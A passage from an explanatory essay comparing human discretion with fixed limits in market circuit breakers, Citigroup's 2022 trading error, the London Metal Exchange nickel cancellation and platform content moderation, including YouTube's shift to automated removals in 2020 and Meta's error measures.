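Chen thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. He saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index's fall approached 7 percent. The bad news was real, and investors were working out what companies were worth during a pandemic. He would like regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. That would make halts harder to predict, but someone would have to either decide within minutes what counts as disorderly or write a more complicated rule in advance.

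### Is there a magnet effect?

In 2016 an advisory committee's subcommittee on market quality wanted to move the first American threshold from 7 percent back to 10, partly because selling in China seemed to have intensified near the limit. The MWCB Working Group disagreed, and the one person who belonged to both bodies came to agree with the working group after seeing the data from March 2020. The S&P 500 fell 6.1 percent on March 11 without reaching the 7 percent threshold, and 12.2 percent on March 16 without reaching the second threshold of 13 percent. In April 2025 the index lost 6 percent in a day after President Trump announced new tariffs, but it did not reach 7 percent.

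The group also argued that the 7 percent level did not particularly attract the index, because the index kept falling after each halt. This is weak evidence, because a 7 percent halt can happen only once a day, so nobody had reason to fear that threshold after the reopening. A magnet effect would show up before the halt, in the way prices approach it.

Chen and colleagues examined that approach using trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. They measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the distance shrank, trading increased, prices swung more, and sharp drops became more likely. The swings also grew faster as the distance approached zero. These results fit the model, but markets that have fallen 6 percent are usually volatile wherever the threshold is, and every halt in the data came from the same two weeks. Comparing trading at a 6 percent loss before and after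 the threshold moved from 10 percent to 7 would help, but such days are scarce. From 1962 to early 2021, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent below the previous close only 16 times.

Laboratory experiments avoid that shortage. Subrahmanyam's review describes one by Ackert, Church and Jayaraman in which participants traded under rules like the NYSE's and traded faster as the price neared the threshold. Price limits on single securities are far more common than market-wide halts, but studies of them have produced conflicting results. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015), a study of Chinese stocks, cites evidence of a magnet effect in Korea and of the reverse in American Treasury bond futures.

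In the two most strongly suspected cases of a magnet effect, New York in 1997 and China in 2016, the next threshold was close and reaching it would end trading for the day. In March 2020 investors risked only a 15-minute wait, and after the first halt the next threshold was six percentage points away. A magnet effect may therefore depend mainly on how long investors expect to be locked in. If so, the American threshold to worry about is 20 percent, the only one that always closes the market for the day. The S&P 500 has not fallen that far in a day since the current thresholds took effect in 2013, and the MWCB Working Group had too little data to draw a conclusion about a magnet effect near 20 percent.

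### The day without the halt

Nobody can observe what would have happened on March 16, 2020, without a halt. Investors might have kept selling until brokers ran out of cash, or buyers might have appeared within five minutes. A market-wide halt stops every American stock at once, so no similar stock keeps trading for comparison.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes around the March 2020 halts with changes in a comparison group. It finds larger price swings and higher trading costs just after reopening, but also more buying of the stocks that had fallen most, and concludes that the halts helped on balance. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, also found that the halts relieved pressure on the market. Winkelmann (2025) studied S&P 500 futures and found that halts delayed the move to a new price and that prices then overshot.

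Lee, Ready and Seguin compared trading halts in individual NYSE stocks with equally large price moves in the same stocks when trading was not halted. According to Subrahmanyam's review, prices were more volatile for a day after the halts than after the matched moves, and trading was heavier for three days. But officials had called those halts at their discretion, often because important news was coming, and that news could explain the difference.

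Researchers who know what happened after a pause can still disagree about whether it helped. Moise studied single-stock pauses in the first four months of 2020 and found that the price afterward moved back toward its earlier level in 76 percent of tier 1 cases and 79 percent of tier 2 cases. She takes this as a sign that most pauses came from a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers, not from news about the company. A supporter of pauses could say that they prevented harm by giving buyers time to arrive before shares were sold at bad prices. A critic could call them false alarms because the price would have recovered anyway, perhaps sooner, as the prices of many funds were doing in August 2015 when pauses interrupted them.

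Comparing days just below the 7 percent threshold with days just above it could help show the effect of a halt, because the days would otherwise be nearly the same, but there are few such days. From 2013 to early 2021, the S&P 500 fell as much as 6 percent on only five days, and trading halted on four of them. The fifth, March 11, 2020, is an imperfect comparison because investors who sold that afternoon knew that trading would stop at 7 percent.

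## Traders and exchanges with discretion: Citigroup and the London nickel market, 2022

No official can override a market-wide halt, but people still decide whether an unusual order should go ahead and whether trades at absurd prices should stand. Two cases in London in 2022 involved such decisions. On March 8 the London Metal Exchange (LME) suspended nickel trading and canceled about $12 billion of intentional trades. On May 2 a Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings and mistakenly sent out $196 billion of sell orders. Both institutions then adopted stricter hard limits.

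### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A Citigroup trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade, using a basket, which is a set of orders for many stocks entered together. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. One unit cost about $7,684, so the program created orders to sell $444 billion of shares across 349 stocks. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, describes what happened to the basket at each of Citigroup's controls.

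The trader first checked a field that should have shown the basket's value. A price feed was down, so the program used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total. The trader clicked "Execute", and the basket met these controls:

| Time (a.m.) | Control | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:56 | Pop-up with 711 messages, 18 visible without scrolling | Mostly soft warnings | Trader overrode every soft warning |
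| 8:56 | Limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares per order | Hard limits | Blocked 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| 8:56 | Final confirmation showing a total of about $196 billion | Approval | Trader clicked "OK" |
| 8:56 | Entry checks in the trading system | Automatic | Rejected 7 orders worth $7 billion (missing data, closed markets) |
| From 8:56 | 284 alerts about large orders | Veto by a monitoring desk | Nobody on the desk acted |
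| 8:56 to 9:10 | Suspension of unusual orders during trading | Automatic, but staff could release orders | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| 9:10 | Cancellation | Veto by the trader | Stopped the rest |

Orders worth $189 billion reached the trading algorithm, which splits each order into small pieces and spreads them over the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader canceled the orders, and Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes.

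### Hard limits and soft warnings compared

The same $444 billion order triggered both soft warnings and hard limits within a minute, but only the hard limits stopped any of it, blocking 56 percent.

The warnings were badly designed. The trader could override them all with one click, without scrolling through the list, which mixed them with messages about the hard limits. The most useful warning should have given the value of the whole basket, but it showed only that market data were missing. The trader also approved a final confirmation that gave a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount, which is some reason to doubt the FCA's view that well-designed pop-ups make traders stop and review an order. In a statement quoted in Daily Sabah's *UK regulators slap Citi with $79M fine over trading, control failures* (2024), a regulator described this person as an "experienced trader".

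The hard limits had faults too. The limit of $2 billion per order was about 12,000 times the average order in the intended basket, which was worth about $166,000, so it was too high to catch an ordinary slip. There was no hard limit on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, and it would have canceled every order in the basket. So would a limit of 95 percent of a stock's average daily trading volume, which Citigroup already applied to orders that bypassed its algorithms, but not to orders like these.

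Live monitoring was slow. Eight minutes before the mistake, the desk that normally watched such orders handed over to a team that usually monitored clients' orders, because staff were on leave. As the market fell, the covering team called other desks and checked newswires to find out why, but didn't connect the fall to Citigroup. A third team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team sent an email at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

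The trader found the error at 9:07, on a screen that showed the desk's overall risk. It should have shown a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising prices, but it showed a growing bet of $800 million on falling prices. That figure alerted the trader because it contradicted a definite expectation, after 711 messages had failed to do so. The trader also had time to act because the algorithm sold slowly, selling less than 1 percent of what it received in 14 minutes. If it had sent everything to the market at once, a veto at 9:10 would have been nearly useless.

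One of the automatic suspensions, which caught only eight orders, relied on an outdated threshold. It stopped trading in a stock once the price had moved 15 percent from its level when the order arrived. The threshold had been 5 percent until March 2020, when staff raised it because of the pandemic's volatile markets, and nobody had reviewed it since.

Within 11 days Citigroup restored the 5 percent setting, cut the limit per order to $250 million, and added the $4 billion basket limit and the 95 percent volume limit. The FCA fined it £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

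Warnings are still needed under the new limits. If a trader enters a basket 50 times too large, it will be worth $2.9 billion and pass under the $4 billion limit. Its average order will be about $8 million, far below the limit for single orders, so the trader's attention may still be the only protection for most of the basket.

### Price bands that staff could switch off

The nickel case began with a short squeeze. Several firms, including the Chinese company Tsingshan, had large short positions, which lose money when the price rises. As the price rose, short sellers bought nickel to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further. Nickel for delivery in three months closed at about $29,000 a metric ton on Friday, March 4, 2022, and reached $50,300 on Monday. LME executives mostly attributed the rise to fears that sanctions on Russia would reduce supply. They couldn't see the short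 positions that traders had built up outside the exchange.

Like the American exchanges, the LME had price bands, but its operations staff could widen them or switch them off. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), one band was so wide that it had never restricted trading in any metal. When it first did, early on Monday, the night staff in Hong Kong widened it from $2,350 to $6,000.

On Monday afternoon an LME committee considered stopping trading whenever the price rose by a set percentage. It decided against this because a limit might block a genuine price change and would be technically difficult to apply, and because most of its members expected the price to fall. It also wanted more work on the rules first. A board member assured a worried member firm that the exchange could still intervene "on a discretionary basis". But nobody told the Hong Kong staff, usually two people, to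 call a senior manager if the price kept rising. In Shanghai, by contrast, a circuit breaker suspended nickel trading on both days, after rises of 12 and 15 percent.

At 4:49 a.m. London time on Tuesday, with nickel at $60,000, the Hong Kong staff switched the bands off. Traders were complaining about rejected orders, and the staff understood their job as letting genuine trades through. Colleagues in London had told them the day before that suspending the bands was fine. The Hong Kong staff reported the suspension by email to managers who were off duty. In the next 79 minutes the price rose to $101,365.

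*Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (Males, 2024), the main judgment in a later appeal, treats the bands as a check for mistakes, which traders could get past by confirming that they meant the trade. The FCA says the bands were also meant to slow extreme price movements, including those caused by genuine trades. In practice they were a hard limit only until junior employees switched them off, and the LME had no written rule about when employees could do this. Those employees had no training in recognizing a disorderly market, and the executives who were supposed to make that judgment did not learn until about March 9 that the bands had been off.

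### Why the exchange canceled the trades

Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, woke at about 5:30 and saw the price climbing. By 5:50 he had concluded that the market was disorderly, because he knew of no news that could explain the rise. The LME suspended nickel trading at 8:15.

The exchange then had to decide what to do about the morning's trades. Its clearing house, LME Clear, guarantees every trade and collects collateral, called margin, from member firms, which owe more when the price moves against them. At Tuesday's price of about $80,000, the firms would have owed another $19.75 billion by 9:00. Monday's calls had come to about $7 billion, and three firms had missed the first deadline. Staff expected at least five firms to default and thought four others were at risk. The clearing house would have had to take over the defaulting firms' short positions and buy nickel to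 close them, raising the price and causing more defaults. LME Clear's chief executive, Adrian Farnham, called this a "death spiral".

Chamberlain, Farnham and other executives met for 52 minutes. According to Males, they considered four options:

- They could let the trades stand and collect margin at the new prices, which risked the spiral.
- They could let the trades stand but collect margin at Monday's closing price of $48,078. This would have required only $570 million more. Farnham refused, because the clearing house would have been guaranteeing trades at up to $100,000 with collateral based on less than half that price.
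- They could change the prices of the trades, which would have bound people to deals they had never agreed to.
- They could cancel the trades.

Chamberlain chose to cancel every nickel trade made since midnight. Nobody at the meeting could say when the market had become disorderly, so he went back to Monday's close, the last point he trusted. Some of the canceled trades were probably orderly, since nickel still traded near Monday's prices for a while after the market opened at 1:00 a.m. The LME announced the decision at 12:05 p.m. The courts valued the canceled trades at about $12 billion, and the FCA valued them at $13.4 billion.

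### The losers' objections

Two firms sued over the cancellation. The hedge fund Elliott said it had lost $456 million in profits, and the trading firm Jane Street put its loss at $15 million. The High Court dismissed both claims in November 2023 (Swift and Bright, 2023, *Elliott Associates and Jane Street Global Trading v The London Metal Exchange*). Jane Street responded that market participants should be able to trust that trades made in good faith will be respected (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). Elliott appealed and lost in October 2024.

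Elliott argued that the LME could cancel trades only under a published policy and had none for this situation. It also objected that the exchange had not heard from the firms that would lose from the cancellation, although other firms worried about margin had phoned Chamberlain and at least one had urged him to cancel. It said he should have let the trades stand and used Monday's price to calculate margin, and that canceling protected one group of traders at the expense of another. Finally, it noted that he had not investigated why the price rose and didn't know that his own staff had switched off the price bands.

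Males rejected each point. A proper hearing might have taken until the next day, leaving the clearing house short of collateral while firms close to default could have gone on trading other metals. Knowing about the bands would not have made the market less disorderly. Setting margin at Monday's price would have left the clearing house exposed, and the cancellation served the whole market. According to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*, the court accepted that Elliott's trades were a form of property, but one always subject to the LME's power to cancel. As for a published policy, Males thought it difficult to define exceptional circumstances in advance and perhaps undesirable to try.

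The courts decided whether the LME had acted lawfully, which is an easier standard to meet than whether it had made the best choice. Elliott's complaint about the phone calls still has some merit, because executives who must decide within hours hear most from people who already have their numbers. Swift and Bright also note that the LME and its clearing house are commercial companies, and the clearing house's own exposure was part of the problem. The courts found no favoritism, but a rule written months earlier would have raised less suspicion, because the people writing it could not have known whom it would help.

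### The fine and the daily limit

In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, the FCA's first fine against a recognized investment exchange. The fine was for inadequate controls from 2018 onward, not for canceling the trades. The failings included poor training, vague instructions about when to call managers and no written policy on suspending the bands.

By the time nickel trading resumed on March 16, 2022, the LME had introduced daily price limits for all its base metals. The limit for nickel was 15 percent up or down. Under that limit, the price would have needed nine trading days to rise from Friday's close to $101,365.

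A daily limit caps the total price move in a day, which the bands could not do. Even if the Hong Kong staff had left the band at $6,000 an hour, the price could have passed $75,000 by 7:30, when executives met to discuss a suspension. Keeping that band would have prevented the spike to $101,365, but firms might still have been unable to pay the margin calls. With a 15 percent limit on Tuesday alone, the price could not have gone above about $55,300. If margin rises in proportion to the price, firms would have owed roughly $5 billion, which is less than they had paid on Monday, instead of $19.75 billion.

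The committee's worry about blocking genuine price changes was reasonable. However, one LME manager estimated on Monday evening that only the first 10 to 15 percent of the day's rise came from possible sanctions, and the rest from short sellers buying to limit their losses. If that is right, a 15 percent limit would have let through most of the justified rise. But a limit also prevents short sellers from buying their way out once the price reaches it, and their losses on private contracts may keep growing. The LME now also requires weekly reports of those private positions.

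### The 60 percent cut-off of 2010

American exchanges also had to choose a cut-off after the flash crash of May 6, 2010. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 p.m., just before the worst of the crash. They canceled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

If a stock was trading at $40 at 2:40, an investor who sold it at $16 got the shares back. An investor who sold at $16.50 lost more than half the shares' value and had no remedy. Cancellation could also hurt firms that bought during the crash. Suppose a firm bought a share at $15 and sold it at $30 as the price recovered. If the exchanges cancel only the purchase, the firm has sold a share it doesn't own and must buy one at $40, so it loses $10 instead of making $15. A firm that fears this may stop buying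 during a crash, when buyers are most needed. Traders complained to regulators that the process had not been transparent.

In September 2010 the SEC approved numerical thresholds for canceling trades. When a disruption affects five to 20 stocks, exchanges cancel trades at least 10 percent away from the reference price, usually the last price before the disruption. When it affects more than 20, the threshold is 30 percent. Under the 30 percent threshold, exchanges would have canceled sales of the $40 stock at $28 or less. The threshold is still arbitrary, since a sale at $28.10 would stand, but a firm deciding whether to buy at $29 knows whether the trade will be canceled.

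### Rules for events nobody foresaw

In all three cases, people used their discretion and institutions set numerical limits afterward. This is weaker evidence for fixed limits than it seems, because it is easy to identify a threshold that would have prevented a failure once the failure has happened, and traders' correct decisions are as poorly documented as those of air-defense crews. Fixed limits can also fail in new conditions. On Monday, March 7, the nickel price moved so much that it exceeded maximum values coded into the LME's software for calculating closing prices, which delayed the closing price.

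The LME's defenders can also point out that a strict rule against canceling trades would have left the exchange with only bad options on March 8. Males called the price movement "a once in a generation event", according to Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*, and Kaplow's account implies that rules are rarely worth writing for something so infrequent. But a price limit applies to any sharp rise, so nobody had to predict a squeeze on Tsingshan to set one, and the committee had discussed a limit the afternoon before.

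A rule for what to do afterward is much harder to write. The right decision on March 8 depended on which firms were about to default, how much collateral the clearing house held and what else those firms were trading. British rules therefore require exchanges to be able to restrain trading when prices move sharply and to cancel trades in exceptional cases. A fixed limit can take effect at 4:49 in the morning, when two junior employees are on duty, and give executives time to make the decisions that require judgment.

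## Content moderation: written rules, and the loss of human reviewers in 2020

Content moderation means finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules. A large social media company makes such decisions about millions of posts, whereas the London Metal Exchange had to decide only once whether to cancel a morning's trades. Moderation errors are either missed harms, where a harmful post stays up, or false alarms, where an acceptable post is removed. The companies write the criteria, and the reviewers who apply them often have only seconds for each post. In March 2020 the pandemic sent most of those reviewers home, and for several months software made many of the decisions alone.

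### From gut feeling to a rulebook

Facebook's early moderators had about a page of guidance. Dave Willner, who later replaced that page, remembered a list of things to delete, such as "Hitler and naked people". Charlotte Willner, who moderated content there before him, said most of her training amounted to "Feel bad? Take it down". YouTube began in much the same way, with a team of ten in mid-2006 working in shifts from a single page of bullet points.

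This worked while the moderators were recent graduates in California and most users were American college students. Then the number of posts grew and people joined from all over the world. Facebook opened an office in Dublin in 2009 and another in Hyderabad, India, in 2010, and began outsourcing reviews. By 2016 users were flagging more than a million items a day, most of which broke no rule. Cultural differences made it harder for reviewers to agree, but people with similar backgrounds disagreed too. If you told forty college students to delete all racist speech, Willner said, they would not "agree with each other about what's racist".

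Willner wrote most of the first rulebook in 2009. It had about 15,000 words, and later versions ran to more than 80 pages. He tried to replace every term that depended on a reviewer's feelings with something the reviewer could see. He explained that reviewers can consistently apply a ban on photos of orange hats, but not one on photos of ugly clothes.

Under the rule on threats, for example, reviewers looked for four details: a time, a place, a method and a target. A threat with any three was credible. "I'm going to stab Lisa H. at the frat party" has a method, a target and a place, so reviewers had to remove it. A threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve didn't count as credible, because nobody could carry it out. Two reviewers on different continents would probably agree about both. But a message that named only Lisa and a knife wouldn't count as credible under this test, even if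 the sender meant it.

Some of the rules look absurd. A contractor's version, leaked in 2012, banned pictures of internal organs but allowed crushed heads "as long as no insides are showing". Bullying was even harder to write rules for, because it depends on the history between two people, which a reviewer can't see. Facebook decided to remove a post if a private individual complained that it was about them and they didn't like it. Jud Hoffman, who developed the rules with Willner, was sure people abused this rule to get posts removed.

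Written rules also made training easier. Training in Hyderabad accidentally showed that a single instruction relying on reviewers' judgment could bring back the problem the rules were meant to solve. Facebook gave reviewers there a list of visible features that made a picture too sexual, followed by a general instruction to remove anything else that felt pornographic. Within a day or two, wrong decisions spiked because the team was deleting pictures of open-mouth kissing.

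Extensive training can make people's judgments more alike. In experiments by the law professor Dan Kahan, judges largely agreed on legal problems designed to provoke political bias, while law students and members of the public split along political lines. But judges have had years of practice, and a company that needs thousands of reviewers can't take years to train them.

### The photograph from Vietnam

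In 2016 Facebook removed a post by the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland because it included a famous 1972 photograph of a naked girl running from a napalm attack in Vietnam. The photograph fell under Facebook's ban on child nudity, even though the ban was meant to protect children from exploitation, not to hide evidence of what war does to them.

Gillespie (2018) argues in *Custodians of the Internet* that Facebook removed the photograph deliberately, although much of the press treated the removal as thoughtless or even automatic. A paid reviewer almost certainly made the decision. Facebook had come across the photograph many times and had a specific policy on it, and trainers had used it as an example of a post to remove.

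Whoever wrote the rule may not have had this photograph in mind, but by 2016 the company had considered the photograph and decided to apply the rule anyway. That decision is easier to defend than it sounds, because an exception for historically important pictures would have required reviewers to judge historical importance in seconds, and the rulebook was meant to eliminate that kind of judgment.

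Facebook restored the photograph after protests in Norway. Under a later compromise, it may show a news agency's picture of child nudity behind a warning label if the context is famine or war crimes. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, describes this as one of the policies that need more context and can't always be applied at scale. Specialized teams often handle such policies, so the ordinary reviewer's rule can stay simple, provided that someone sends unusual cases to the right team.

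### From rule to removal

A post can go through several checks. The first, often made before anyone else sees the post, compares it with pictures the company has already judged. To detect known images of child abuse, for example, a program called PhotoDNA turns a picture gray, lays a grid over it and calculates a number for each square. These numbers form a signature, called a hash, that still matches if someone alters the picture slightly. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stores such signatures in what it calls Media Matching Service banks. It also takes part in a database of terrorist content that several companies share, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group (CDT, 2022).

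Matching can't find a new picture or a new insult, so companies also use classifiers, models that learn from posts people have labeled and estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule. The company chooses what happens at each score. It might remove everything above 0.95, send posts between 0.6 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and leave the rest. If it lowers the upper threshold to 0.9, it removes more harmful posts immediately, but also more harmless ones without anyone reviewing them.

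Such thresholds let researchers measure the effect of removal by comparing comments just above and just below them. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) did this with 412 million Facebook comments. In threads of up to 20 comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even among other participants. Hiding a comment made little difference. A missed harm in a short thread can therefore lead to further harms, which the expected-cost formula should include in Cm.

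In the mid-2010s, Facebook had three tiers of moderators. Those in the lowest tier could remove a post, leave it up or pass it on. Several of them often received the same post, and if they disagreed, a more experienced moderator decided. Lawyers and policy staff at headquarters handled the hardest questions.

The last check is an appeal. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, a senior YouTube reviewer who didn't make the original decision looks at the video again. When software only flags a post, a reviewer must approve the removal. But if the software removes the post itself, a person looks at it only if the owner complains, and by then the post has been down for some time. In that case, an appeal is more like Railway's window for undoing a deletion than a veto.

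### One wrong entry in an image bank

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest, showing three officers beating a figure on the ground. Sixteen months later Meta removed it because it matched an image in one of the company's banks of banned images. A human reviewer had wrongly judged that the cartoon broke the rules, and the bank applied that judgment to every copy. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, describes the result as a mass removal in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

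Of the people whose copies Meta removed, 215 appealed, and 98 percent of them won. Reviewers had corrected the same mistake about 210 times, one post at a time, but Meta left the cartoon that caused it in the bank until the Board took up the case. Similarly, the analyst's warning about the school in Minab did not reach the target database.

The appeals probably represent a small part of the damage. On YouTube in 2020, fewer than 3 percent of removals led to an appeal. If Facebook users appealed at the same rate, 215 appeals would mean more than 7,000 removals.

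In this case the appeals contained all the information Meta needed. If it had suspended any bank entry once ten people had appealed and most had won, the tenth appeal would have taken the cartoon out of the bank, and the other 205 people might never have had to appeal. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta carry out this kind of review for images with many successful appeals, set a time limit for removing wrong entries, and publish error rates for the banks. It was particularly concerned that Meta didn't measure how accurate the banks were under each policy. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta replied that it was testing a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeals to find the causes of false alarms. That should work for a popular cartoon, but an image that only four people have posted may never attract enough appeals.

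### YouTube without its reviewers

When the pandemic began, many moderators couldn't work from home. Some lacked the equipment, and companies didn't want people to review private or disturbing material in rooms they shared with their children. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube said they would rely more on software and warned that this would cause mistakes. Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation* urged them to preserve the data, because the pandemic had created a natural experiment in which researchers could compare moderation before and after the change.

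YouTube normally has software flag videos and people review them. Every quarter, reviewers clear millions of flagged videos that break no rule. In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube says that once most reviewers were gone, it chose to let the software remove videos without human review, even though this would take down more harmless ones. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining staff had time to check, which would have left more harmful videos up.

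The table's removal figures are from Tubefilter (2020), and its appeal and reinstatement figures are from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. All the figures originally come from YouTube's own transparency report.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
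| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals rose by 87 percent, slightly less than the doubling YouTube claimed. Owners appealed about the same share of removals as before, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. There were 159,000 more appeals and 120,000 more reinstatements, as if three out of four of the extra appeals had succeeded.

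In September, YouTube began to bring more reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans".

### How much the appeals can show

These numbers are an incomplete measure of what reviewers contribute, because appeals can reveal only mistaken removals. If the software left a violent video up, there was no removal to appeal, so the table omits harmful content that the software missed.

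It doesn't count all the false alarms either. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), 42 percent of the removed videos had no views, and their owners may not have cared enough to appeal. If every wrongful removal led to a successful appeal, 1.4 percent of the second quarter's removals were mistakes. If owners who didn't appeal would have won as often as those who did, half the removals were mistakes, or about 5.6 million videos. The same calculation gives a range of 0.7 to 25 percent for the first quarter. The two ranges overlap so much that the appeals alone can't prove that the error rate rose.

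YouTube's description of its normal process is better evidence. If reviewers used to clear millions of flagged videos a quarter, and YouTube then began removing many such videos without review, wrongful removals must have risen by far more than the 120,000 that owners got reversed.

YouTube also changed its removal thresholds while it had fewer reviewers. It deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. In terms of the expected-cost formula, the company lowered m and let f rise because it considered Cm very high there. We therefore can't tell from the results how software would have compared with human reviewers under the old thresholds.

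Child safety also became a larger part of the total, and it included dares and challenges posted innocently. A change in the mix of appeals can double the reinstatement rate without any change in accuracy. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 percent of spam appeals and 60 percent of child safety appeals succeed. If child safety rises from 30 to 80 percent of appeals, with spam making up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 25 to 50 percent.

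YouTube put extra staff on appeals, so it may have decided more of them within the quarter, or decided them more carefully. It also stopped issuing strikes, which can lead to a creator losing the whole channel, for most videos that no person had reviewed. Creators who knew they had broken a rule then had less reason to appeal, which would raise the success rate. The quarters also overlap, because reviewers began to leave in March, creators have 30 days to appeal, and a video reinstated in one quarter may have been removed in the quarter before.

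The success rate of appeals depends heavily on who appeals. In a later quarter for which Google gives figures, owners appealed 482,453 of about 9.5 million removals, or 5 percent, and won 15 percent of those appeals. That success rate was much lower than in early 2020, but YouTube reversed about the same share of all removals, 0.8 percent compared with 0.7 percent in early 2020.

### Facebook's missing removals

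The opposite kind of error was more visible at Facebook. The company relied heavily on people to find posts about suicide and self-injury, and it acted on 911,000 such posts in the second quarter of 2020, down from 1.7 million in the first. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reports that Instagram also removed fewer of these posts, and less content involving child nudity and sexual exploitation. After more reviewers returned, Instagram's actions on suicide and self-injury rose from 277,400 in the second quarter to 1.3 million in the third, and its actions on child exploitation roughly doubled.

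This suggests that many harmful posts stayed up in the spring, though removals can also fall because people post less. The drop on Facebook had also begun earlier. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* gives a figure of 5 million for the last quarter of 2019. The number fell by two-thirds in the following quarter, even though reviewers were still at work for most of it. If Facebook had removed nothing in the last two weeks of March, the number would have fallen by only about 15 percent. Instagram's rebound is therefore stronger evidence, although Rosen credits better software for some of that quarter's improvement.

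Facebook's removals of hate speech, by contrast, rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million between the first and second quarters, mostly because it had expanded automated detection in several languages. The number of mistaken removals is unknown, because Facebook couldn't always offer appeals that spring and the number of appeals fell sharply.

Moderation of suicide and self-injury posts may have suffered more because reviewers' decisions on individual posts also helped the software find identical and nearly identical copies. When reviewers went home, some later automatic removals were therefore lost too. An image bank applies correct decisions to every matching copy, just as it spread the mistake in the case of the Colombian cartoon.

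Fixed lists also need people to maintain them. Gerrard (2020, *The COVID-19 Mental Health Content Moderation Conundrum*) notes that users invent new code words when a platform restricts a hashtag. After a ban on "#proana", which promotes anorexia, people might write "#proanaaa". A list of banned tags quickly becomes outdated unless staff look for new spellings. Gerrard also reports that in March 2020 Facebook's spam rules repeatedly removed links to articles in The Atlantic and BuzzFeed by mistake. The company blamed a bug.

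### Errors and injuries among reviewers

Reviewers also made mistakes before March 2020. Even then, a quarter of appeals to YouTube succeeded. Reviewers work under strict performance targets and have to memorize complicated rules that change often. In the contractor's leaked rules, the guidance on animal insides, threats, caricatures, bodily fluids and Kurdish flags changed from one version to the next. A reviewer who had learned the old version perfectly would make the same mistakes on every post affected by the changes, much as outdated software would.

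Meta measures moderation mistakes by having people label a sample of removed posts as correct or incorrect removals. Meta says these people also make mistakes, so it may have two of them label the same post and a third break a tie. The reported error rate is therefore the rate at which later reviewers disagree with the original decision. If these reviewers misunderstand a rule in the same way as the people who trained the software, they will label the software's resulting mistakes as correct removals.

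The work also harms the people who do it. Gerrard cites long-running research that found that post-traumatic stress disorder is common among reviewers, and in May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to current and former moderators for mental health problems caused by the job. The expected-cost formula leaves out this harm because it counts only errors. Using software instead of reviewers for the worst material prevents some of the harm even if the software is no more accurate, though it prevents less where people still have to label such images to train the software.

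### Meta removes less

In January 2025 Meta decided that its software had been removing too much. It focused automated enforcement on illegal content and severe violations, and for less serious ones it would mostly wait for a user to report the post. Unlike YouTube in 2020, it accepted missing more harmful posts in order to remove fewer harmless ones.

By the second quarter of 2025, weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75 percent since the effort began, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). But a company that removes fewer posts will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgment stays the same.

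Meta has since published a better measure, precision, which is the share of removals that were correct. In the terms of the expected-cost formula it is

p(1−m) / [p(1−m) + (1−p)f]

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct. The most recent figures, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), are about 91 and 92 percent, so roughly one removal in ten is a mistake. Meta also says that it wrongly removes less than one in a thousand posts, which is consistent with that error rate because it removes less than 1 percent of all posts. People post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, and for every 100 billion, one in a thousand would mean up to 100 million wrongful removals.

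Precision doesn't measure how much harmful content the company misses. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts are harmful. A system that misses 10 percent of them and wrongly removes 0.1 percent of the rest takes down 900 harmful posts and 99 harmless ones, for a precision of 90 percent. If the company raises its thresholds, the system might miss half the harmful posts and wrongly remove 0.05 percent of the others, or about 50. Precision would rise to 91 percent and wrongful removals would fall by half, but the number of harmful posts missed would rise from 100 to 500.

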